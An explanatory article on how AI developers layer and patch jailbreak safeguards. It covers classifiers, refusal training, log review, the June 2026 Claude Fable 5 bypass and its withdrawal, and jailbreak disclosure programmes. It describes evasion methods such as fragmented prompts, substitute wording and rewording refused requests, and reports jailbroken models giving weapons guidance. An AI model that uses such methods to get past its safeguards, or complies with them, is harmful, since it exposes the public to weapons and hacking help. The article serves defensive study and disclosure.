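# How AI developers revise safeguards after they fail: patches, workarounds and the effort to keep pace

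## What safeguards are and what it means to patch one

In AI safety, a safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. These models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They learn from huge collections of text and code, and some of what they learn could help a person build a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers therefore add safeguards before they release a model, but some of these fail in use. A patch is a change that a developer makes to a safeguard after such a failure, and a workaround is a new way past the changed safeguard.

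The restrictions are hard to design because many requests are dangerous from one person and useful from another. In a 2026 post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign work such as debugging. Penetration testing, in which a specialist breaks into a system at its owner's request, is high-risk dual use. It differs from a crime only in who the person is and whether they are authorised, and the text of a request rarely establishes either.

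Developers must plan for two kinds of adversary. One is a person who wants help with something the developer forbids. The other is the model itself, which may get round a restriction while working as an agent, carrying out a long task with software tools and little supervision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a statement on the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, covers both. An agent's original instructions may be harmless, so a filter for harmful requests would not flag them. For agents, developers rely more on containment, which cuts the agent off from outside systems, and on monitors that check its reasoning and actions and can halt the task.

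### The layers a request passes through

Developers combine several safeguards, usually in layers. A request from an ordinary user reaches them in roughly the following order.

The first safeguards are account and access rules, which set who may use a model and under which restrictions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that in June 2026 the company released one underlying model under two names: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer, for a small group of trusted partners in defensive security. OpenAI has its model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk. Such rules classify customers without assessing individual requests, and they fail if someone else uses a customer's credentials. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers chemical, biological, radiological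 and nuclear weapons, says the company pays outside firms to watch for markets in leaked access keys, especially keys from organisations with exemptions.

The prompt then goes to an input classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that reads the request and, if it scores as harmful, blocks it before the model writes an answer. But the classifier's only evidence is the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Anthropic researchers Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got past input classifiers by scattering fragments of a harmful request through harmless text and having the model reassemble them.

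The next safeguard is the model's own refusal training. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times report, describes the usual method: the developer shows the model thousands of requests that it should decline, and the model learns to recognise others like them. The model has the whole conversation to work with, so it has more context than a filter on a single prompt. But it normally lacks the user's other conversations, and the system that decides whether to refuse is the same one the attacker is trying to mislead. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Gains like this should be discounted somewhat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says attacker models wrote its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to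 score badly. The card's jailbreak tests also leave out the classifiers that run in production.

An output classifier reads the model's answer as it is written and can cut it off partway, so it can catch a harmful answer even when the question looked innocent. But if it receives only the answer, an attacker can have the model write in substitute words that make sense only alongside the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran an input and an output classifier together, partly so that the input classifier would block attempts to fool the output one. Cunningham and colleagues replaced that pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. They compared the two designs by red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission. Thirteen serious attacks succeeded against the older pair in 695,000 queries,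 and two succeeded against the exchange classifier in 226,000. That is about half the rate, though two attacks are a small number to base a rate on. The new classifier also cost about 50% more to run. The team later reduced the cost with a very cheap detector that reads the model's internal signals during every conversation and sends only about 5.5% of traffic on to a larger classifier. In systems like this, the layers no longer operate in a simple sequence.

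The last layer is log review, which happens after the model has answered. Because no user is waiting, developers can use slower and more powerful classifiers. These can outperform the real-time ones, according to Anthropic's 2025 report. Log review can also reveal patterns that no single conversation shows, which can lead the developer to restrict or ban an account. According to the New York Times report, Anthropic used this kind of monitoring to discover that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were using Claude against roughly 30 companies and government agencies. But log review cannot take back an answer, and there is an enormous volume of traffic to review.

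Sources disagree about how much stacking safeguards helps. "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others," an Anthropic spokesperson told the New York Times. But Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, describes tests in which layered protections failed once attackers wrote prompts that targeted each filter in sequence. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence for this. Their internal-signal detector's scores agreed less closely with an ordinary classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the detector with an ordinary classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone.

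### Jailbreaks, success rates and false positives

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail to stop what they were built to stop. For example, a cooking assistant might have a rule against giving dessert recipes. A user asks for a short story in which a baker reads a cake recipe aloud, and the assistant writes the story with the recipe included. "Bypass" is a broader term for any successful way past a safeguard, such as using a borrowed account.

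If the same story works for biscuits, ice cream and nearly every other dessert, the jailbreak is universal, meaning it unblocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that consistently gives harmful and accurate information, rather than a one-off bad reply. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because serious attempts to cause harm need sustained help. Anthropic's 2025 report assumes that a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

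Researchers define a "universal" jailbreak differently, so counts from different studies can't be compared directly. Sharma and colleagues required a technique to work on a majority of the test questions in a domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of leading models by the research group FAR.AI, required success on more than 75% of attempts in at least one of five domains. Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak of their final system, meaning one that drew answers to all eight of their test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

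The attack success rate is the share of attempts with a given attack that get past the safeguards. If the baker story produces a recipe in 30 of 100 tries, its rate is 30%. Even an attack with a low rate can be likely to succeed eventually, because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The International AI Safety Report, as summarized by Help Net Security, puts the chance of success against current protections at about 50% when attackers get ten attempts. Under the same assumption, that is about 7% per attempt. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the formula probably understates a patient attacker's chance of success.

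A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that shortly after the launch of Claude Fable 5, the system handed the question "What is protein?" to a less capable model, though it later answered the question normally. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The share of ordinary traffic that a safeguard flags can still be small. In a month-long trial, the final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of queries. That average is a poor guide to how often a safeguard would flag a security engineer, whose everyday questions closely resemble the requests it is meant to block.

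### Moving a boundary instead of correcting a line

An engineer can usually fix a software flaw by finding the faulty line, correcting it and running the old attack again to confirm that it fails. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and a badly written program executes it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that programmers can prevent this by writing queries so that the database can never treat a user's text as a command. Websites took many years to adopt this fix, but it works against every wording of the attack.

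Language models have no equivalent place to make the repair. A model receives the developer's instructions and everyone else's text as one stream and predicts the next piece of text from it. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection, which exploits this by planting instructions in material the model processes. He also warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because attackers can reword them endlessly. Jailbreaks come from the user rather than from planted text, but users can reword them in the same way.

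Patching a safeguard means changing a learned boundary between the requests it blocks and those it allows. In simplified form, a classifier gives each request *x* a score *s*(*x*), higher for requests that look more harmful, and the system blocks the request when the score reaches a threshold *t*. The classifier learns *s* from examples, while the developer picks *t*, often by deciding how many refusals users will tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set thresholds so that most of the classifiers they compared would block 0.1% of a public collection of real chats. A patch can lower *t*, which blocks more requests near the threshold, including harmless ones. It can also retrain the classifier on examples of the new attack, which changes *s* even for requests that nobody had in mind.

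When Anthropic patched Fable 5 in June 2026, the retrained classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Retraining the model itself can cause side effects in areas further from the one the developer meant to change. After researchers trained a model to give insecure coding advice, it produced unsafe instructions in unrelated areas, according to Help Net Security. Timm and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's model Grok. With expert guidance, they found ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains the newer version had a comparable number or more. A new version changes much besides its safeguards, so this is weak evidence about patches in particular, but it does show that an improvement in one domain need not carry over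 to another.

Separate classifiers are easier to change without disturbing the rest of the model. In a 2025 report, Anthropic estimates that it can often adjust them in 1 to 10 days, while attacks that call for a new kind of defence take weeks or months to address. Testing the result is harder than testing corrected code, because a figure such as "over 99%" covers only the prompts the developer thought to try. Timm and colleagues adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them, reasoning that developers patch widely circulated prompts but the underlying mechanism still works with new wording. Anthropic concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, and that a fully robust model is probably impossible.

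### The stages of the cycle

1. Someone observes a failure. It may be an outside researcher, a member of the developer's own red team or an analyst reading the logs.
2. The developer rates it, asking how much harm the bypass makes possible and how easily others could use it.
3. The developer builds a patch by retraining a classifier, training the model further or tightening access.
4. Testers try the patch against the reported attack, against older attacks and against ordinary requests.
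5. The developer releases it to users.
6. Attackers respond with variants, and any that succeed begin the cycle again.

Developers can depart from this order in urgent cases. Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. The policy page of Anthropic (2026) also preserves a plan from October 2024 under which the company would adjust the model's prompting to reinforce its safety rules until a patch is ready. Such stopgaps shorten the exposure window, the time from an attacker's first use of a bypass until a patch stops it. The window opens before the first stage, since an attacker may use a bypass for weeks before anyone else notices.

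### Models that no one can patch

The cycle depends on the developer's control of the running model. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. Some developers keep the weights private and answer requests from servers they control, where one patch protects every user. Others publish the weights for download. Access rules, classifiers and log review then exist only if the person running the model adds them, because refusal training is the only one of the five layers built into the weights. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies already made.

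Freely available software can also strip refusal training from downloaded copies of a model with very little effort, according to the New York Times report. "Now you can just do it from your phone," said Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice. Some researchers try to remove the dangerous knowledge itself, but a limited amount of further training can often restore it, according to Help Net Security's summary. By the same summary's estimate, downloadable models are less than a year behind the leading private ones. If so, an attacker blocked by a patch to a private model may be able to get the same capability from a downloadable model, without safeguards, in less than a year.

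## One full cycle: the bypass of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later, after researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards and the US government restricted who could use it. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Officials, journalists and the company have publicly described nearly every stage of this cycle, but Amazon's report on the bypass appears never to have been published.

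### The release and the first claims

Fable 5 worried officials because of its origins. In April, Anthropic had given an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of companies under a programme called Project Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as able to find unknown flaws in heavily examined software and combine them into complete attacks. Glasswing's members were supposed to fix their own software before criminals found the same flaws. Fable 5 then gave the public access to a successor of that model, and only its safeguards kept ordinary users from its full hacking abilities.

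In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours red-teaming the safeguards. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak. The company also began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could study attacks, a change that it says hurt it with customers.

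Within days, a researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator said he had bypassed the safeguards and obtained material on hacking and chemistry. Anthropic replied that his examples did not prove a real jailbreak, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026).

Amazon's finding had much larger consequences. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, were testing Fable 5 that same week and told Anthropic about the bypass. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Herrera and Nolan base this account on two people familiar with Amazon. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the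 next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

### The directive of 12 June

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An administration official told Axios that officials talked to Anthropic for hours early in the day and failed to persuade it to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The source said the caller cited a "national security threat" and gave no further details.

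At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that from then on the company needed a licence to send either model abroad or to let any foreign national in the United States use it. US export rules treat giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology as an export, even if that person lives in the country, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer, had a script sending Fable 5 a one-word message about once a minute. He got his last reply just before 9:58 p.m. and an error message a minute later.

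Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order, so the severity of the government's response is a poor measure of how dangerous the bypass was. Herrera and Nolan relate that the Washington Post found the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic over the growing list of organisations with access to Mythos. Semafor's source said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Anthropic says officials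 never raised this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak.

### What the bypass yielded

Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and created Microsoft's first programme for paying outsiders to report flaws, read Amazon's report because Anthropic asked for her opinion. She summarised it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 and two other Claude models open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but complied with a reworded one. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing repairs.

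According to Anthropic, the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The company's 12 June statement mentioned only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and it first publicly mentioned the exploit on 30 June. Kahn (2026) explains in Fortune that although the technique produces repairs, an attacker could use it to look for targets, because the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it.

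Anthropic defended itself mainly by comparing Fable 5 with weaker models. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. It then tested eight models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them reproduced the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers only what other models already offered.

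But Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product during a dispute about that product. It did not publish Amazon's report with the results, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. Moussouris's description supports Anthropic's, but she was assessing the report and does not describe running the models herself.

The code in Amazon's tests also limits the comparison, because every flaw in it was either publicly catalogued or planted by the researchers. Weaker models might match Fable 5 on flaws like these and still fall well behind it on difficult, undiscovered flaws, where the Mythos models are supposed to excel. Anthropic says the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". That may well be true of the cases in the report, but the published evidence doesn't show what a more determined attacker could have obtained with the same technique.

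### The dispute over a fix

According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X the next day that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks also argued that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly call a bypass of the guardrails around that weapon minor. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

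The two sides agree that Anthropic kept the model online when officials first objected, and that it considered the finding minor. They disagree about whether the company had a fair chance to act. If Anthropic's source is right about the 90-minute deadline, withdrawing the model was the only one of Sacks's two options still possible on Friday afternoon, because retraining and testing a classifier takes longer than that. Amazon had warned the company earlier, but Kahn could not establish when.

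According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, some officials wanted more than a fix for this one bypass and insisted on guardrails that no one could bypass. Many AI security experts replied that every current model is vulnerable to some form of jailbreak and that nobody knows of a technical fix. Anthropic had taken the same position on 12 June, adding that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It said it aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to catch successful attacks quickly through monitoring. It argued that if regulators recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, they would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

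Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but no developer has shown the experts' technical point to be wrong. It is harder to say what a government should conclude from it. Regulators could decide to tolerate narrow bypasses. They could also decide that if a model would be dangerous without its safeguards, and nobody can guarantee those safeguards, the developer should not offer it to the public at all. An official who spoke to Axios took something like the second view, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems.

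Moussouris had a different objection, that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" because the requests were legitimate. Defenders need to ask a model to find a bug, repair it and test the repair, so a filter that reliably blocked such requests would also block their work. Even if developers could build a filter that no rewording could fool, they would still have to decide whether to block these requests.

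Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter in which about 100 security professionals asked the government to lift the controls. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. According to Moussouris, her colleagues had not read Amazon's report when they signed. The letter therefore provides useful evidence about what other models can do in daily security work, but little evidence about this particular bypass.

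The administration never settled publicly on what would end the restrictions. Sacks said it wanted them lifted once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, while other officials spoke of unbreakable guardrails or of securing government systems first. Another source, in an Axios story that Willison quotes, suggested that an "attitude fix" by Anthropic might be enough. Sacks's was the only technical demand that Anthropic could meet with a patch.

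### The new classifier and the return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington over the weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government first relaxed its restrictions, allowing Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Semafor put their number at more than 100, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. The Commerce Department did not mention any change for Fable 5 in its letter that day, as Fortune (2026) noted. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, presumably because officials could approve its users one organisation at a time. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its safeguards had to work against anyone.

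Anthropic patched Fable 5 with an improved classifier, trained to recognise and block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company worked closely with the government on it. By Anthropic's figure, the reported technique still gets through in under 1% of cases. The company says the model may then give some information, but too little detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic does not say how much the patch increased false positives, how many prompts it used to measure the block rate, or how much their wording varied.

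Opus 4.8 is an odd substitute if the purpose is to deny attackers this kind of help. In Anthropic's own comparison, it was one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the exploit. If that comparison is sound, blocked requests go to a model that can fulfill them, and the patch removed little danger. The patch matters more if the comparison is flawed, but then Anthropic was wrong to call the finding minor. On the company's own evidence, the new classifier did more to end the dispute with the government than to make attacks harder.

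Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the government, tested both the original and the patched safeguards. Anthropic reports that the researchers agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". The public has only Anthropic's account of this verdict, with no test results to support it. If that account is accurate, the department's testers thought highly even of the original safeguards, whose bypass had led the same department to impose export controls.

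Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. In return, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations. Anthropic also opened a programme for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks and began drafting a common severity scale with other companies.

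Eighteen days passed between the directive and its withdrawal. Anthropic had estimated in 2025 that it could often adjust a classifier within ten days, but it has not said when this one was ready. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay came from engineering and how much from negotiation.

Moussouris considered her warning confirmed. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she wrote that the new guardrails interfere with defensive work and pass it to a weaker model, while attackers keep using other systems. She was right about the interference with defensive work, which Anthropic concedes. But if the 99% figure is accurate, the company blocked the technique almost completely, which weakens her claim that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed.

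On 4 July, Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) described an X thread in which the security researcher Vitto Rivabella claimed to have jailbroken the model two days after its return. The outlet attributed the story to "online rumors", and no reliable source has confirmed it. Talk of a second withdrawal is also unsupported, as Anthropic's post about the model's return still carried no notice of one in late August.

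## How failures come to light

Anthropic learned of the Fable 5 bypass from Amazon, a major investor whose researchers knew whom to tell. Most people who find a bypass have no such contacts, and people who plan to use one have reason to keep it secret. Developers therefore search their own traffic, hire testers and take reports from strangers. Each method misses failures that another might catch, and some failures are missed by all three.

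### Traffic, logs and intelligence

Automated monitoring is the quickest way to find failures, since a developer can learn of an attempted attack within seconds. But a bypass often succeeds because the classifier scored it as harmless, and then nothing in the records marks the conversation as unusual.

Monitoring is better at revealing an attacker's failures than their successes. A technique that works 1% of the time will fail 99 times, on average, before it first succeeds, and a long run of blocked requests from one account is easy to spot. But some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so an attacker can practise on one model and use only the finished technique on another.

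Stored logs let a developer review exchanges after they happen. Anthropic keeps every prompt and answer on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, and wants to use these logs to study attacks and reduce false positives. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), an analyst firm's advice to corporate customers, explains that this retention rule also applies when customers reach the models through another company's platform. The rule overrides earlier contracts in which Anthropic had agreed to store nothing, and customers cannot opt out. Anthropic says it will not train new models on the data, will record each time a person reads it, and will delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

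A developer that receives a report of a bypass can search its logs for earlier use, but only as far back as the 30-day limit. If an attacker starts on 1 July and a researcher reports the same technique on 15 August, the logs go back only to 16 July. The developer then cannot tell when the attacker started or what they obtained in the first two weeks. If a weapons project takes months, the logs of its early stages could be deleted before it ends.

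Threat-intelligence teams study the attackers, using account records and information from outside the company. Anthropic recently disrupted attempts to use one of its models to support biological weapons development, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in their attacks. This intelligence can show who is attacking and what they want, which is hard to learn from a single prompt. But it usually arrives after the attackers have started, and a report that a group teaches jailbreaking doesn't give engineers the prompts they need to build a patch.

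### Hired testers and government institutes

Red-teaming before release is the only method that can find a bypass before attackers have access to the model. It also lets a developer hire people who can recognise a dangerous answer. In 2025 an AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist and biosecurity expert at Stanford University, to test an unreleased chatbot. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that the chatbot told him how to plan a massacre. A tester without his training might not have known whether to take the answer seriously.

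Government institutes also test models, though not always for bypasses. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint team from the British and American institutes, assessed what Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 could do in cybersecurity. Such an assessment helps officials judge how much an attacker would gain from a bypass, but it does not show how many bypasses exist. There was also little time to act on any findings, because Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, after which it could not recall them.

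Testers have limited time and ideas. Fable 5's pre-launch testers missed the bypass that Amazon's researchers found within three days. Testers also cannot make developers act on what they find. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release and has personal contacts at others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that even with these advantages, FAR.AI's experience has been uneven. Developers listen, but they dispute how severe a finding is, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and do not promise to act on any given finding.

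### Bounties and their terms

In a bounty programme, a company pays outsiders for the flaws they report. This brings in skilled people whom the company would never have thought to hire. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. These were the terms in August 2026:

| Route | Scope | Who may submit | Payment | Confidentiality |
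|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI bug bounty | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | Yes | A non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Anthropic bug bounty | The same weapons | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Yes | Participants may not discuss any jailbreak outside the programme without consent, even after a fix |
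| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | No | No agreement to sign; researchers may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected developers |

Anthropic runs the cyber programme through HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports from security researchers. It announced the programme on the day the government lifted its controls on Fable 5. It also said then that it was setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and that it would notify the government of significant jailbreaks.

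Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic made its cyber programme more open than its weapons programme because of outside pressure, since weapons jailbreaks are hardly less dangerous. The timing supports this explanation. But another possible reason is that a software owner can repair a flaw after a model has revealed it, while nobody can withdraw instructions for a weapon once they are public.

There is a clear case for secrecy before a patch exists, because anyone who reads about a working jailbreak can use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but object that the secrecy has no end date, so outsiders never learn how serious the failures were or how quickly the company fixed them. The terms also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

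Under coordinated disclosure, a practice in ordinary software security, researchers report a flaw privately, give the company a limited time to fix it, and then publish. This works well when the fix is permanent, but a patched jailbreak may work again after some rewording, so publishing the full method remains risky. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the exact prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms. This seems a reasonable compromise, although a skilled attacker might still learn something from a general description.

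The confidentiality terms also put some researchers off. On the forum Hacker News, users objected that participants in OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 had no recourse if the company rejected a submission, and that people outside the programme had no responsible way to report at all. One interested user wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". It is unclear from forum comments how many capable people stay away, but a programme that admits only selected applicants excludes some of them from the start. Some bounties also run for just one or two months and cover one product or type of attack, so a researcher who finds something afterwards can no longer submit it.

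Much of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's evidence comes from their own dealings with developers, and Gleave's organisation has a stake in how companies treat outside testers. Readers can check their complaint about confidentiality, because they quote the companies' published terms. Their claim that developers play down severity is harder to check from outside, because developers mostly do not publish the criteria they use to grade submissions. Developers do have an incentive to play down severity, since a company that advertises how well its model withstood testing has something to lose by confirming a universal jailbreak.

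### Reports that nobody asked for

Someone outside these programmes can still write to the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. When the two tried Google's alternatives, they found a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for reporting illegal content, neither of which had room to explain how a jailbreak works. The button produced no acknowledgement, and Google warns on the form that it may take no action.

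Google has defended this approach, arguing that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if Google is right about how long fixes take, that is a weak reason not to collect reports, since its engineers would still need to know what to work on.

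SpaceXAI directs such reports to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that companies may avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could help someone sue them for negligence. They point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm, though it later backed away from the bill. The testimony shows that at least one developer worries about liability, but not that any developer has ignored a report for that reason. Reports could also go unanswered because too few staff handle them, and an outsider could not tell the difference.

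Mindgard, a security company that tests AI systems, had a similar experience with Moonshot. In July 2026 it found that it could jailbreak two of Moonshot's models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, and get advice on biological weapons and assassinations. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, said that a jailbroken Kimi also gave unprompted recommendations on other harmful topics. Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later, according to bdnews24's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which relays a BBC report. Mindgard published its findings on 12 September. It says Moonshot made contact only after the BBC had asked Moonshot for comment that month.

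Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Mindgard asks a company to acknowledge a report within seven days. If at least three attempts to make contact over 30 days or more bring no response, Mindgard may bring in an outside coordinator such as CERT/CC, which has brokered software fixes between researchers and companies since 1988. When a company stays silent, Mindgard moves towards publication. In this case it published 47 days after its first email. Press accounts mention only that email and one follow-up, so it isn't clear whether Mindgard made the third attempt its policy calls for.

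Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny, had begun an internal review and was talking to Mindgard. It also told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests. That does not rebut the report, because a model can refuse nearly every plain request for help with a weapon and still comply when someone uses a jailbreak.

The danger is hard to judge because, as Mint notes, the researchers did not establish whether the models' advice would work. Mindgard also sells protection against this kind of failure. It further claims that hackers could use a compromised K2.6 to run code on connected computers and reach the internet. That may be the easier problem to fix if those computers belong to Moonshot, but no patch will reach the copies of Kimi that other people run.

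Companies often respond to Mindgard's reports. *Disclosures*, the firm's own running tally since mid-2025, lists 156 reported vulnerabilities, of which companies accepted 132 and patched 98. But the tally covers many kinds of flaws in AI products, including ordinary software flaws, for which companies have had decades to set up reporting channels. A similar channel for AI may be developing. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, although it depends on developers choosing to take part.

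### Public posts and private bypasses

Many jailbreakers post their findings on X. The developer can then learn of a bypass within minutes, but so can everyone else, and attackers can use it until a patch is ready. Posts are also unreliable. For example, Pliny the Liberator and Vitto Rivabella claimed to have bypassed Fable 5, but their claims are unconfirmed. A developer must investigate such claims to learn which ones need a patch.

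Pliny reportedly said on 24 July 2026 that he was withholding a universal jailbreak. No developer appears to have confirmed receiving it, and there is no public sign that anyone else has tested it or that a patch has stopped it. Mindgard could not get a developer to answer its report, whereas in this case developers are waiting for details that only Pliny can give. Withholding the method keeps it from criminals, but if it works, the weakness is still there and someone else could find it.

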